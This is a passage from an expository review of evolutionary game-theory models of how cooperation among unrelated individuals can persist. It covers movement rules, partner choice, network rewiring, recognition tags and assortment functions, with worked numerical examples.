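Pepper and Smuts (2000), in *A mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin*, proposed a process they call environmental feedback, which they also described in a 2002 article. It has two conditions. Cooperation must affect the quality of the place where it happens, and individuals must be more likely to leave poor places than good ones. Their example is feeding restraint, which works like this:

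1. Each forager feeds where it is. Cooperators leave some of the food to regrow, while free-riders eat as much as they can.
2. A forager is likely to leave if the place has become poor, and likely to stay if it is still rich.
3. A forager that leaves settles somewhere else, without needing to know who lives there.

Cooperators and free-riders follow the same rule, leaving a place when its food runs out. This happens where there are many free-riders, while places with many cooperators keep their residents. Cooperators therefore spend more of their time near other cooperators, even if none of them are related.

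In a 2006 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Pepper found that this process can make unrelated neighbours as genetically similar as close kin. It can also produce negative assortment, which favours spiteful behaviour. Pepper expects the process to favour whichever social trait is already common, so it may protect established cooperators better than it helps rare ones. *The Evolution of Cooperation in an Ecological Context*, which adds alarm calls to the feeding model, predicts that whether altruism takes over a mixed population depends strongly on the habitat's spatial structure.

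### Walk Away

The biologist and psychologist Athena Aktipis applied the same idea to the company an individual keeps. *Principles of cooperation across systems* sums up her Walk Away rule as "stay if things are good, otherwise leave". She introduced it for pairs in 2004, and Aktipis (2011), in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, extended it to groups playing a public goods game:

1. Play the game with the current group.
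2. Compare the payoff with a fixed threshold.
3. Stay if the payoff reaches the threshold, and otherwise leave.

An individual following this rule needs to notice only its own payoff. It doesn't have to remember anyone or work out which member of the group is free-riding.

A simple calculation shows how much assortment this can create. Suppose half of a large population cooperates, and everyone starts in random pairs playing the donation game. After each round, players leave partners who gave them nothing, and everyone without a partner pairs up again at random. Pairs of cooperators stay together permanently, while all other pairs break up.

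| Round | Share of cooperators' partners that cooperate | Share of free-riders' partners that cooperate | Assortment r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.82 |

Over ten rounds r averages 0.60, so cooperators earn more than defectors if b is more than about 1.7 times c. If only one individual in ten cooperates, the average drops to 0.28 and b must be about 3.6 times c. Rare cooperators take longer to find each other, so they can spread only if they play many rounds before reproducing. Spreading would be harder if moving reduced their payoffs, since three-quarters of the players lose their partners after the first round.

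In Aktipis's group simulations, cooperators had the advantage when individuals tolerated few free-riders (a high threshold). High thresholds caused a lot of movement at first but little by the end.

Individuals may be unable to move far, or to move before others copy the free-riders. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011) examines both limits on a grid with half its sites empty. A cooperator that meets a free-rider moves to an empty site within reach, if there is one. If two free-riders meet, one of them moves. From time to time, everyone may copy a more successful neighbour.

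Cooperation succeeded over the widest range of costs and benefits when players could move only one step at a time and played many rounds between bouts of copying. With fewer rounds, free-riders converted many cooperators before large clusters could form. Free-riders also drove one another away, and broke up small clusters as they wandered. But once clusters were large, wandering free-riders arrived at the edges alone and switched to cooperation.

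Moving in space usually changes several neighbours at once, so a player can't drop one free-rider and keep everyone else. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* gives this as the main reason movement did not seem to increase cooperation among human volunteers.

### When cooperators stick together more

Moving individuals can also sort themselves without deliberately leaving bad groups, if cooperators tend to stay closer to others than free-riders do. Earlier models assumed this difference or linked it genetically to cooperation, but Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017) let it evolve in *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*.

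Each individual in their simulations inherits two separate traits. One determines whether it cooperates. The other is its cohesion, or how strongly it tends to stay with its neighbours. Cohesion is costly, as it might be for an animal that has to watch its neighbours or a cell that has to make a sticky coating. Some simulations represent animals that move themselves, and others represent microbes carried by a turbulent fluid. A generation has four steps:

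1. Individuals start at random positions and move around, forming groups that merge and split.
2. Each cooperator pays c, and the other members of its group share a benefit of b. A cooperator on its own pays c and helps nobody.
3. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, minus the cost of cohesion, and then die.
4. Their offspring inherit both traits, with occasional mutations, and scatter at random.

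Scattering the offspring ensures that neighbours are no more closely related than any two members of the population. Individuals can't detect who cooperates, and they don't move in response to their payoffs. The simulations start with only non-cohesive free-riders, so any assortment has to evolve.

Over speeds spanning several orders of magnitude, cooperation rose well above its level in populations without cohesion. It did poorly at very low and very high speeds, where groups could not form. Joshi and colleagues measured r in each generation by comparing individuals with the other members of their groups. Cooperators increased when rb was larger than c, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Assortment was positive when cooperators were more cohesive than free-riders.

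To see why a difference in cohesion is enough, suppose half the population cooperates, and 60% of cooperators but only 40% of free-riders join large, well-mixed groups, while everyone else stays alone. The groups are then 60% cooperators. A cooperator has a 60% chance of being in a group where 60% of the members help, so it receives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of b. A free-rider receives an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of b. Cooperators therefore do better than free-riders if 0.12b exceeds the cost of cooperating plus the cost of their greater cohesion.

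Free-riders can close this gap by becoming more cohesive, and in the simulations they did so about one generation after the cooperators. Averaged over many generations, the two types were equally cohesive. Cooperators gained only while they were more cohesive than free-riders, so cooperation kept rising and falling.

Joshi and colleagues explain the cycle with a simpler model in which individuals are either cohesive or solitary:

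1. Almost everyone is solitary. Mutation produces a few cohesive cooperators, which start to form groups.
2. Once groups contain enough cooperators, being cohesive pays. Cohesion spreads quickly, with cooperators ahead of free-riders.
3. Nearly everyone is cohesive. The difference that sorted the population has gone, and free-riders gain ground.
4. With too few cooperators left, groups are no longer worth the cost of joining them. Both types become solitary, and the cycle starts again.

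Groups become worth joining when the share of cooperators in them exceeds

c_s / [b(n − 1)/n − c],

where c_s is the cost of being cohesive and n is the average group size. With b = 100, c = 0.1, c_s = 2 and groups of ten, this is only about 2%. The cost of cohesion is essential to the cycle. If cohesion were free, everyone would end up in one large group, and free-riders would win as in any well-mixed population.

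The threshold is low because helping costs very little relative to its benefit. Joshi and colleagues' main simulations use b = 100 and c = 0.1, so cooperation can spread when r is just over 0.001. With the same benefit and cost, cooperation could spread in the earlier model of migrating groups with up to about 500 migrants per group per generation. The simulations show that assortment can evolve in a moving population of unrelated individuals, but they are weak evidence that it would be strong enough for cooperation to spread if helping cost a tenth of the benefit. Cooperation became rarer in the simulations as its cost increased.

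### Groups that gain and lose members at random

In some species, and often among people, groups form casually, as individuals join, stay for a while and leave. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, added this process to the Snowdrift game, in which cooperators share the cost c of a task that is worth b to everyone in the group. Lone individuals join groups at one rate and group members leave at another, whether or not they cooperate, so r is zero.

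Free-riders can still disappear because they are sometimes alone. A lone cooperator clears the snow and gets b − c, while a lone free-rider stays stuck and gets nothing. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, almost everyone cooperates, and individuals spend half their time alone and half in pairs. A cooperator gets 2 alone and 2.5 in a pair, averaging 2.25. A rare free-rider gets 0 alone and 3 in a pair, averaging 1.5, so it can't invade. If everyone were always in a pair, the free-rider would get 3 against the cooperators' 2.5 and could invade.

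The highest cost at which full cooperation is stable depends on how likely an individual is to be in a group of each size. When lone individuals are more attracted to larger groups, Fontanari and Santos find that full cooperation is stable if c/b is below about 0.61, even if the average group becomes extremely large. This assumes that an individual is equally likely to be in any group, whatever its size. But an individual picked at random is more likely to be in a large group, because large groups have more members. Fontanari and Santos find that in this case c/b must be smaller than the fraction of groups that consist of one individual. That fraction shrinks towards zero as groups grow, so even a small cost eventually makes full cooperation unstable.

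The second way of counting seems closer to what an individual experiences as it moves between groups. Either way, the result applies only to tasks that are worth doing alone. In the public goods game, where every contribution adds the same amount, Fontanari and Santos find no significant benefit from casual groups.

### Free-riders that follow

Free-riders can also evolve to move differently from altruists. Koella (2000), in *The spatial spread of altruism versus the evolutionary response of egoists*, simulated a population in which the distances over which individuals interact and disperse evolve together with altruism. Altruists kept both distances short, while free-riders evolved longer ones, which helped them remain common. In some cases the two types formed alternating stripes. Altruism still spread as easily as it did when the distances were fixed.

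Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013), in *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, let mobility and cooperation evolve together on a grid. Mobility could help cooperators escape free-riders or help free-riders catch them. In the simulations, cooperation survived, with free-riders continually chasing cooperators.

Running away does not always help cooperators, though. In *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, Funk and Hauert (2019) modelled a population that can't survive without its public good, such as bacteria that need a shared substance to protect them from a poison. They compared four ways individuals might direct their movement.

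| Who moves, and where | Effect on where individuals live | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators move towards cooperators | Dense patches form | More cooperation, but slower spread into empty space |
| Free-riders move away from free-riders | Patches form | More cooperation and a better chance of survival |
| Free-riders move towards cooperators | Differences in density even out | Higher risk of extinction |
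| Cooperators move away from free-riders | Differences in density even out | Higher risk of extinction |

Moving towards cooperators and moving away from free-riders can lead in opposite directions. A cooperator that seeks other cooperators heads for the middle of a patch, while one that avoids free-riders tends to head for the edge, which thins out the patch and reduces the public good. When movement is purely random, patches form more easily if free-riders move faster than cooperators. Cooperators that move faster than free-riders lose their patches and gain no protection.

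The effects on survival apply when the public good is only slightly too weak to sustain a well-mixed population. Cooperators that were strongly attracted to each other could eliminate free-riders completely, but that result is less certain because the simulated patches developed such sharp edges that the outcome depended on how finely the simulation divided space.

### How many bad encounters to tolerate

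Avoiding free-riders may also have no effect at all until movement passes a certain level. Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, studied habitat patches in which many individuals play the Snowdrift game. Free-riders leave at a constant rate. Cooperators leave after meeting free-riders a certain number of times in a row, which makes their rate of leaving

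[D/(C + D)]^a,

where C and D are the numbers of cooperators and free-riders in the patch and a is the number of bad encounters they tolerate.

With two patches and a = 3, both patches ended up with the same mixture when the link between them was weak, and the cooperators' avoidance made no difference. Once the link's strength passed about 7.6, in units of the free-riders' leaving rate, cooperators formed a majority in one patch and largely abandoned the other. On larger networks, a patch with at least 15 links of strength 1 was enough to cause such a split. The cooperators' "safe havens" tended to form in well-connected patches, though not in the most connected ones.

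More tolerant cooperators formed havens at lower rates of movement. When the share of free-riders doubles, cooperators that leave after one bad encounter (a = 1) leave twice as fast, while those that leave after three (a = 3) leave eight times as fast. Leaving after one bad encounter can never overcome the mixing that movement otherwise causes, because that takes a steeper response.

Aktipis's cooperators, by contrast, did best with little tolerance. The two models differ in how bad a group should be before an individual leaves, but both may require individuals to treat good and bad groups very differently. A Walk Away threshold is a steep response, because an individual always stays in a group above it and always leaves one below it. The games also differ. Fahimipour and colleagues prove that their kind of haven can't form in the prisoner's dilemma, because such a haven requires cooperators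 and free-riders to coexist stably within a single patch.

### Leaving good company

In another recent model, from *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, cooperators' offspring are more likely to leave groups with many free-riders. All offspring have the same basic chance of moving to another group, and those of cooperators have an additional chance of α(1 − y)^γ, where y is the share of cooperators in the parent's group. Cooperators' offspring leave almost any group that contains free-riders if γ is small, but only groups where free-riders are very common if γ is large.

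When the basic chance of moving is very low, cooperation in a five-player public goods game requires

b/c > 5 × [1 − (α/c)·(2 − γ)/(3γ(γ + 1))].

Without the additional migration, b/c must exceed 5. If α equals c, this threshold falls to 1.7 with γ = 0.5 and 4.2 with γ = 1, but rises to 5.1 with γ = 3. If everyone moves a lot, the threshold returns to 5 for any γ.

The formula suggests that migration favours cooperators because of which individuals their offspring replace. The migration term doesn't depend on b, the benefit of cooperation, so it would favour cooperators even if their help were worthless. The paper instead explains the effect by sensitive cooperators escaping from free-riders and clustering together.

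Suppose half the population cooperates. In a group with 80% cooperators, a cooperator's offspring has a 20% chance of replacing a free-rider if it stays and a 50% chance if it moves to a random group. In a group with 20% cooperators, the chances are 80% if it stays and 50% if it moves. Extra migration therefore helps cooperators when their offspring leave groups with more cooperators than average and hurts them when the offspring leave groups with fewer. A small γ produces many departures from groups with more cooperators than average, while a large γ restricts departures mostly to groups with fewer. The model assumes that payoffs and the extra migration are both very weak, so it leaves out how movement changes who helps whom, which Walk Away depends on.

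In *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon model adults that play a public goods game and young that then leave with a probability that depends on how many adults cooperated. This dependence evolves. Some of the young that leave die on the way, and the rest compete for breeding places in other groups. In groups of four with b = 1 and c = 0.3, a cooperator loses 0.3 by cooperating and gets back only 0.25, so cooperation fails if dispersal doesn't depend on how many adults cooperated.

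When the young's response to cooperators in their group could evolve, cooperation often took over. This required that the young were initially more likely to leave a group with one cooperator than a group with none, and that dispersal was not too safe. Selection favoured leaving cooperative groups more often because this reduces competition among relatives. Kanwal and Gardner found the same advantage when the young responded to crowding, and Prigent and Mullon suggest that the response to cooperators may have started as a response to crowding.

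Cooperation did better when dispersal was more dangerous. In simulations with 125 groups, the population remained stuck in free-riding when 5% of dispersers died. When 85% died, it switched between free-riding and cooperation but spent more of its time cooperating. If each additional cooperator added less than the one before, full cooperators and full free-riders could coexist. The cooperators then dispersed less overall than the free-riders, but their dispersal rose more steeply with the number of cooperators in the group.

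The contrast with Walk Away comes from what happens after the move. An individual that walks away will play again, so it benefits from finding more helpful partners. In Prigent and Mullon's model, the young move just before competing for a place to breed, when having many successful relatives nearby is a disadvantage. In an animal that does both, selection could favour leaving uncooperative groups at one stage of life and cooperative groups at another.

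Some mammals behave in ways that fit Prigent and Mullon's model. Helpers make meerkat groups larger, and subordinate meerkats are more likely to leave larger groups. But Prigent and Mullon acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that animals respond to the amount of help itself, rather than to group size or body condition.

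## Can partner choice and visible markers keep free-riders out?

The movement rules in the previous section work without recognition, but many animals choose partners by remembering who helped them, watching how others behave, or recognising a scent. This can produce much stronger assortment than movement does, but free-riders also look for cooperators and can carry the same scent.

### Choosing from a sample

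Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment* (2025), study a simple form of choice. An individual looking for a partner meets k random candidates and sees which type each one is. It picks a candidate of its own type if there is one, and otherwise takes one of the others. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator finds another cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. A free-rider ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate, which has probability x^k. Assortment is therefore

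r = 1 − (1 − x)^k − x^k.

With one candidate there is no choice, so r is zero. With two, r is 0.5 if half the population cooperates but only 0.18 if one individual in ten does. The table shows the results for a donation game in which b is three times c, so cooperators gain ground when r is above one-third.

| Candidates, k | r when 10% cooperate | r when 50% cooperate | Cooperators die out if they start below | Otherwise they settle at |
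|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 21% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.998 | 4% | 96% |

Rare cooperators do badly because the candidates they sample seldom include another cooperator. Rarity helps free-riders, because they can't find one another and so end up with cooperators. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that full cooperation is therefore never stable in the prisoner's dilemma, however many candidates each individual sees.

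The rule is also odd for a free-rider, which would earn more by picking a cooperator. If both types looked for cooperators, each would find one with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, and r would be zero. Choice sorts the population only if cooperators can turn free-riders down. The model doesn't include refusals, and it counts only the interactions that an individual starts, so being chosen by others doesn't affect its payoff.

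Choice can also produce negative assortment. If individuals pick the other type whenever they can, r keeps its size but changes sign. With two candidates and half the population cooperating, it is −0.5. This makes little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where free-riders already win under random pairing, but it can greatly change the outcome of other games. In a Snowdrift game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, random pairing leads to 50% cooperators. Choosing one's own type from two candidates raises that share to 86%, and choosing the other type lowers it to 14%.

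Mistakes in judging partners matter most when cooperators are rare. Suppose individuals misjudge one in ten cooperators and one in ten free-riders. If half the population cooperates, 90% of the candidates who look like cooperators are cooperators. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, that share falls to 50%.

### Cutting links

On a network, individuals can refuse a free-rider by cutting the link to it. In the model from *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, 1,000 individuals have 30 links each on average, and half of them cooperate at the start. Sometimes an individual compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour. At other times, a link comes up for review:

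1. Each of the two individuals is satisfied if the other cooperates and dissatisfied if it free-rides.
2. If both are satisfied, the link stays.
3. If only one is dissatisfied, it may redirect the link to a random neighbour of its partner. It is more likely to succeed if it has the higher payoff.
4. If both are dissatisfied, one of them redirects the link, and again the one with the higher payoff is more likely to do so.

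A free-rider's neighbours are good candidates for new partners because the free-rider has been looking for cooperators too. A cooperator may still fail to get away from the free-rider. With b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator with 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 0, while a free-rider in the same position earns 30. Selection in the main simulations is weak enough that the cooperator would still get away 46% of the time.

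The outcome depends on W, the number of link reviews for each chance to copy a neighbour. When W was zero, free-riders took over. When W was above about 4, cooperators eliminated them, even when b was only twice c. On a fixed network with 30 neighbours, b/c would have to exceed 30 for selection to favour cooperation under death-birth updating. When individuals had more links, cooperators needed a higher W because they had more bad links to replace. Stronger selection also raised the required W because cooperators had less time before they copied a successful free-rider.

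*Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics* reports a similar threshold when individuals don't know their partners' types in advance. In that model, individuals play several rounds and remember how often each partner free-rode. Some of them then adjust their links, and cooperators win once a large enough fraction do.

### Protecting the edge of a cluster

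Cooperators on a fixed grid are most vulnerable where the edge of their cluster is ragged. In a donation game with four neighbours each, b = 3 and c = 1, a free-rider in a notch touches three cooperators and earns 9. A cooperator next to it, whose other three neighbours cooperate, earns only 5 and may well copy it. If the cooperator instead replaces this link with one to another cooperator, its payoff rises to 8 and the free-rider's falls to 6, so the cooperator now earns more.

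Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, found that rewiring protects clusters because cooperators on the edge gain links to those inside. They also compared rewiring with moving away. In their simulations, some individuals replaced links to free-riders with links to random members of the population, while others moved to a random empty site and linked to whoever lived next to it. Both groups were more likely to react when they had more free-riding neighbours.

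When everyone moved, cooperation disappeared, even in the Snowdrift game. Individuals could move anywhere, unlike the short steps that helped cooperators in the previous section, and this mixed the population too much for clusters to form. When everyone rewired, cooperation often reached high levels. It did best when some individuals rewired and others moved, although the movers cooperated less than the rewirers. In a sparse population, cooperation did poorly under any mixture because individuals had too few partners.

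These simulations included no penalty for either reaction. Zhang and colleagues note that moving is often the more demanding of the two in nature, which would probably widen the gap. But finding a new partner also takes time and effort, and we can't learn from a model with no penalty for rewiring how much moving or rewiring cooperators could sustain.

### When links change faster than behaviour

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak modeled populations in which links form and break much faster than individuals change type. Each kind of pair is then linked for a steady fraction of the time, φ, equal to the rate at which its links form divided by the sum of its formation and breakage rates. The population evolves as if it were well mixed, but with each payoff multiplied by the φ for that kind of pair.

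In their example, b is 1 and c is 0.5. Links form at a rate of 0.16. They break at a rate of 0.1 between two cooperators and 0.8 between a cooperator and a free-rider. Two cooperators are therefore linked 62% of the time, and a cooperator and a free-rider 17%.

| Payoff to | Permanent links | Fast-changing links |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator with a cooperator | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| A cooperator with a free-rider | −0.50 | −0.08 |
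| A free-rider with a cooperator | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A free-rider with a free-rider | 0 | 0 |

With fast-changing links, cooperating pays better among cooperators, and free-riding still pays better among free-riders. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. In a large population, cooperators take over if they start above about 37% and die out if they start below that. The change happens whenever

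1 − φ_CD/φ_CC > c/b,

where φ_CC is the fraction for two cooperators and φ_CD the fraction for a mixed pair. This looks like Hamilton's rule, but the left side isn't assortment as we have defined it, because free-riders here have fewer partners as well as worse ones. That also explains why full cooperation is stable in this model and not under sampling. A lone free-rider that samples candidates interacts as often as a cooperator does, whereas here it has only about a quarter as many partners.

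Fast turnover alone does not help cooperators if all links last equally long. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, found the same for networks with a fixed number of links, where each broken link is replaced. When their approach is applied to the donation game, links between cooperators and free-riders must break more than b/(b − c) times as easily as links between cooperators. With b = 3c, this threshold is only 1.5.

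Both calculations assume that links settle before behaviour changes. Pacheco and colleagues found in simulations that their result held over a much wider range of speeds than this assumption suggests. But Wu and colleagues' simulations departed from their calculation as behaviour changed more often.

Networks can also change for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as the seasons. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, found a case where such changes help cooperators, although one would expect them to break up clusters and help free-riders. Half of the population forms a star around one hub, the other half is fully connected, and a single link joins the two. The halves swap structures from time to time. If the network never changes and has at least 17 members, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. But if each individual updates its strategy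 once, on average, between swaps, cooperation is favoured in a large population when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds about 7.

This doesn't happen on every network, and Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between two random networks hindered cooperation. But because it can happen, more cooperation on a changing network isn't enough to show that individuals are choosing their partners well.

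### Free-riders that move on

A free-rider that loses one partner can look for another. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates, and cooperators leave any partner that doesn't help them. A free-rider then collects b once from each partner. If it finds the next one immediately, it earns b every round, while cooperators earn b − c, and leaving gives them no protection at all. If it spends w rounds searching between partners, it averages b/(1 + w), and cooperators do better when

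w > c/(b − c).

With b = 3c, an average search of more than half a round is enough. Search time therefore makes it harder for rare cooperators to find each other, but once cooperation is common, it makes losing a partner a punishment. Link-cutting models often include a similar penalty implicitly. In the model with 30 links, for example, a free-rider whose partner redirects their link loses that link and gets no replacement.

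Individuals can leave free-riders without knowing in advance who they are. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008) modelled individuals whose trust in each partner rose or fell with the payoffs from that partner. Individuals with little trust in their partners were more likely to drop a link, and they tended to find replacements among their partners' partners. Cooperators gathered in dense, stable clusters.

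Wu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that cooperators benefit when links between two free-riders break easily, even though this releases both free-riders to look for new cooperators to exploit. Cooperators then needed a smaller initial share of the population to take over. The researchers attribute this to the unequal numbers of links that result when free-riders keep switching partners.

Clusters of cooperators can also break down when their own members switch to free-riding. *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (2009) describes simulations with 100,000 individuals and a million links. When rewiring strongly favoured successful partners, cooperators accumulated links to one another until they were common and well connected. Any cooperator that then switched to free-riding already had many cooperating neighbours to exploit. These switches created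 links between cooperators and free-riders faster than rewiring could remove them, and the level of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly.

Free-riders can also evolve to cut bad links faster. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008), individuals differ in how readily they cut such links, and cooperators and free-riders enter an arms race over speed. Models that give everyone the same fixed speed leave out this competition.

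### Markers and the free-riders that wear them

Choosing partners by past behaviour takes time, and a cooperator still loses c the first time it meets a free-rider. A visible marker, or tag, could warn a cooperator before it helps. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a recognisable trait and also makes them help others with that trait. Biologists call this the green-beard effect, after Richard Dawkins's example of such a trait. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) mentions a real case in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, where one gene codes for a sticky protein that identifies its carriers and directs help to them.

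More often, separate genes control the marker and the behaviour. A mutant can then keep the green beard and stop helping. It receives as much help as any other bearded individual but uses none of its own resources to help others, so its descendants spread among the bearded until the beard no longer indicates a cooperator. A successful marker can also spread until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes anyone, a problem known as Crozier's paradox.

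Some early simulations assumed the first problem did not arise. In a model by Rick Riolo and colleagues, individuals with identical tags always helped each other. McAvity and colleagues report that cooperation collapsed when other researchers let individuals refuse to help those with the same tag. Later work found that cooperation could recover if tags mutated faster than behaviour, so that new tags appeared before free-riders took over the old ones.

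### Tags combined with limited dispersal

*Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) tested tags and limited dispersal separately and together. Each individual's tag is one of four colours, and two other genes determine whether it helps individuals of its own colour and whether it helps those of other colours. All three traits mutate independently, so free-riders can have any colour. With limited dispersal, individuals interact with their neighbours on a grid and leave offspring in empty sites next to them. In the table, cooperators are individuals that help either everyone or only their own colour.

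| Conditions | Cooperators, c = b/3 | Decisions to help, c = b/3 | Cooperators, c = 2b/3 | Decisions to help, c = 2b/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| Tags only | 22% | 15% | – | – |
| Limited dispersal only | 74% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Both | 89% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

When helpers gave up little, tags increased the number of cooperators but not the amount of help, because most cooperators refused to help individuals of other colours. Tags made a large difference when helpers gave up a lot. Without tags, cooperators made up at least half the population only if a helper gave up no more than 47% of what the recipient gained. With tags, the limit was 78%.

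Tags work here because neighbours of the same colour are usually related. *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) reports relatedness in an earlier version of the model with b = 3c. After 2,000 periods, it was 0.33 between neighbours with the same tag and about zero between neighbours with different tags. With b = 3c, Hamilton's rule favours helping only when relatedness exceeds 1/3, so selection was roughly neutral towards helping neighbours of the same colour and acted against helping those of other colours.

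A free-rider with the right colour can still exploit its neighbours, and several steps limit the damage:

1. A red free-rider appears among red cooperators that help only reds. It takes their help, and its offspring replace some of them.
2. If this continues, part of the red region consists of free-riders that get no help from each other.
3. Blue cooperators next to that region help one another but give the red free-riders nothing, so they have more offspring and expand into it.

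Cooperators of one colour therefore limit the spread of free-riders of other colours, but only if several colours survive. The same process explains why relatedness is only 0.33. It was 0.63 after 25 periods, when clusters were small. As clusters grew, offspring settled further from their parents, so neighbours of the same colour were less closely related.

With both tags and limited dispersal, 91% of decisions were cooperative. This fell below 1% if offspring settled at random or individuals met random partners. If all the tags looked alike, 16% of decisions were cooperative, far below the 75% that Hammond and Axelrod later found with limited dispersal alone. The two versions of the model differ in how offspring find places, so the importance of tags depends heavily on how well limited dispersal sustains cooperation without them. Reducing the empty space from 20% to 10% of the grid lowered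 cooperation from 91% to 60%, because offspring had to settle further away.

Cooperation stayed above 75% even when individuals misread whether a neighbour shared their tag 10% of the time. Most neighbours in a cluster share both tag and ancestry, so an occasional mistake changes little, but individuals choosing among strangers don't have this protection.

McAvity and colleagues found that cooperation based on tags doesn't require individuals to compare a neighbour's tag with their own. In their simulations, each individual inherited a list of tags to help, which might or might not include its own. Clusters still formed in which individuals helped only those with their own tag. With more tags, cooperation could survive at higher costs, but when the cost of helping exceeded half the benefit, it did so only with eight tags, and not reliably. When the ability to recognise tags could evolve,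 it rose from nothing, but reached lower levels when the cost of helping was higher.

### Degrees of similarity

Real markers are usually more complex than a choice of four colours. Ants, for example, recognise nestmates by a mixture of chemicals on their bodies. Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, models markers with n traits, each with L possible states. A cooperator helps another individual with probability e^(−αd), where d is the number of steps between their markers and α measures how strongly the cooperator discriminates, so it always helps an individual with an identical marker. Free-riders help nobody. The population is well mixed, and selection is weak.

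Similar markers are useful because they suggest a recent common ancestor, which makes individuals likely to behave alike. Kroumi derives an exact threshold for b/c, above which cooperators make up more than half the population on average. The threshold falls as cooperators discriminate more strongly and as markers have more traits, and rises as behaviour mutates more often.

Marker mutation has a less simple effect. The table shows the formula's results for traits with two states each, when cooperators help only those with identical markers. The mutation rates correspond to a population of 1,000 in which one newborn in 1,000 has its behaviour reset at random.

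| Newborns with a changed marker | b/c needed with one trait | b/c needed with ten traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 50 | 45 | 1.2 |

If markers hardly ever change, individuals can share one for so long that some of their lineages have switched to free-riding. If markers change very often, unrelated individuals come to match by chance, quickly when a single trait allows only two markers but much more slowly when ten traits allow 1,024. The best mutation rate is always in between, and in this example it is higher with ten traits than with one.

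Kroumi shows that markers can favour cooperation without limited dispersal, but assumes that cooperators discriminate. Hammond and Axelrod let discrimination evolve and found that it stayed uncommon when individuals met at random, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Free-riders in Kroumi's model acquire markers only by inheritance and random mutation. The effect depends on similar markers going with similar behaviour, and a free-rider that could copy whichever marker currently attracts the most help would weaken that link.

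## Which patterns of assortment make cooperation evolutionarily stable?

Partner choice, markers and grouping may sort a population well when cooperators are common and badly when they are rare, or the reverse. A single value of r therefore can't show whether cooperation will keep free-riders out. We need to know how r changes with the share of cooperators, p, so we write it as r(p). By Hamilton's rule, cooperators in the donation game average r(p)·b − c more than free-riders, so they gain ground wherever

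r(p) > c/b.

Cooperators can invade if this holds when p is close to 0, and are evolutionarily stable if it holds when p is close to 1. In *Evolution of Social Behavior*, the economist Bergstrom (2002) calls r(p) the index of assortativity and gives the same two conditions for public goods games, with the net cost of contributing in place of c.

### Three patterns

The table compares three patterns for b = 3 and c = 1, so that r(p) must exceed one-third.

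| r(p) | Cooperators' advantage when they are rare | Cooperators' advantage when free-riders are rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Cooperation invades and is stable |
| 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.8 | −0.7 | Both types persist, with 53% cooperators |
| 0.1 + 0.5p | −0.7 | 0.8 | Cooperation is stable once common, but dies out if it starts below 47% |

When r falls with p, it reaches one-third at p = 0.53. Cooperators increase below that point and decrease above it, so the population returns to that mixture after a disturbance. When r rises with p, it reaches one-third at p = 0.47, and the population moves away from that point in either direction. Averaged over all values of p, r is 0.35 in both cases. An average measured across many populations could therefore look high enough for cooperation without showing whether cooperators can invade or persist.

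### Kinship and constant assortment

Help between full siblings is a standard example of constant assortment. In Bergstrom (2001), *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, behaviour can pass from parents to children through genes or imitation. If each child takes after one parent chosen at random, two siblings take after the same parent half the time and therefore behave alike. Otherwise, if parents pair up at random, the sibling cooperates with probability p, the proportion of cooperators among parents. A cooperator's sibling therefore cooperates with probability 1/2 + p/2 and a free-rider's with probability p/2. The difference is one-half however common cooperators are.

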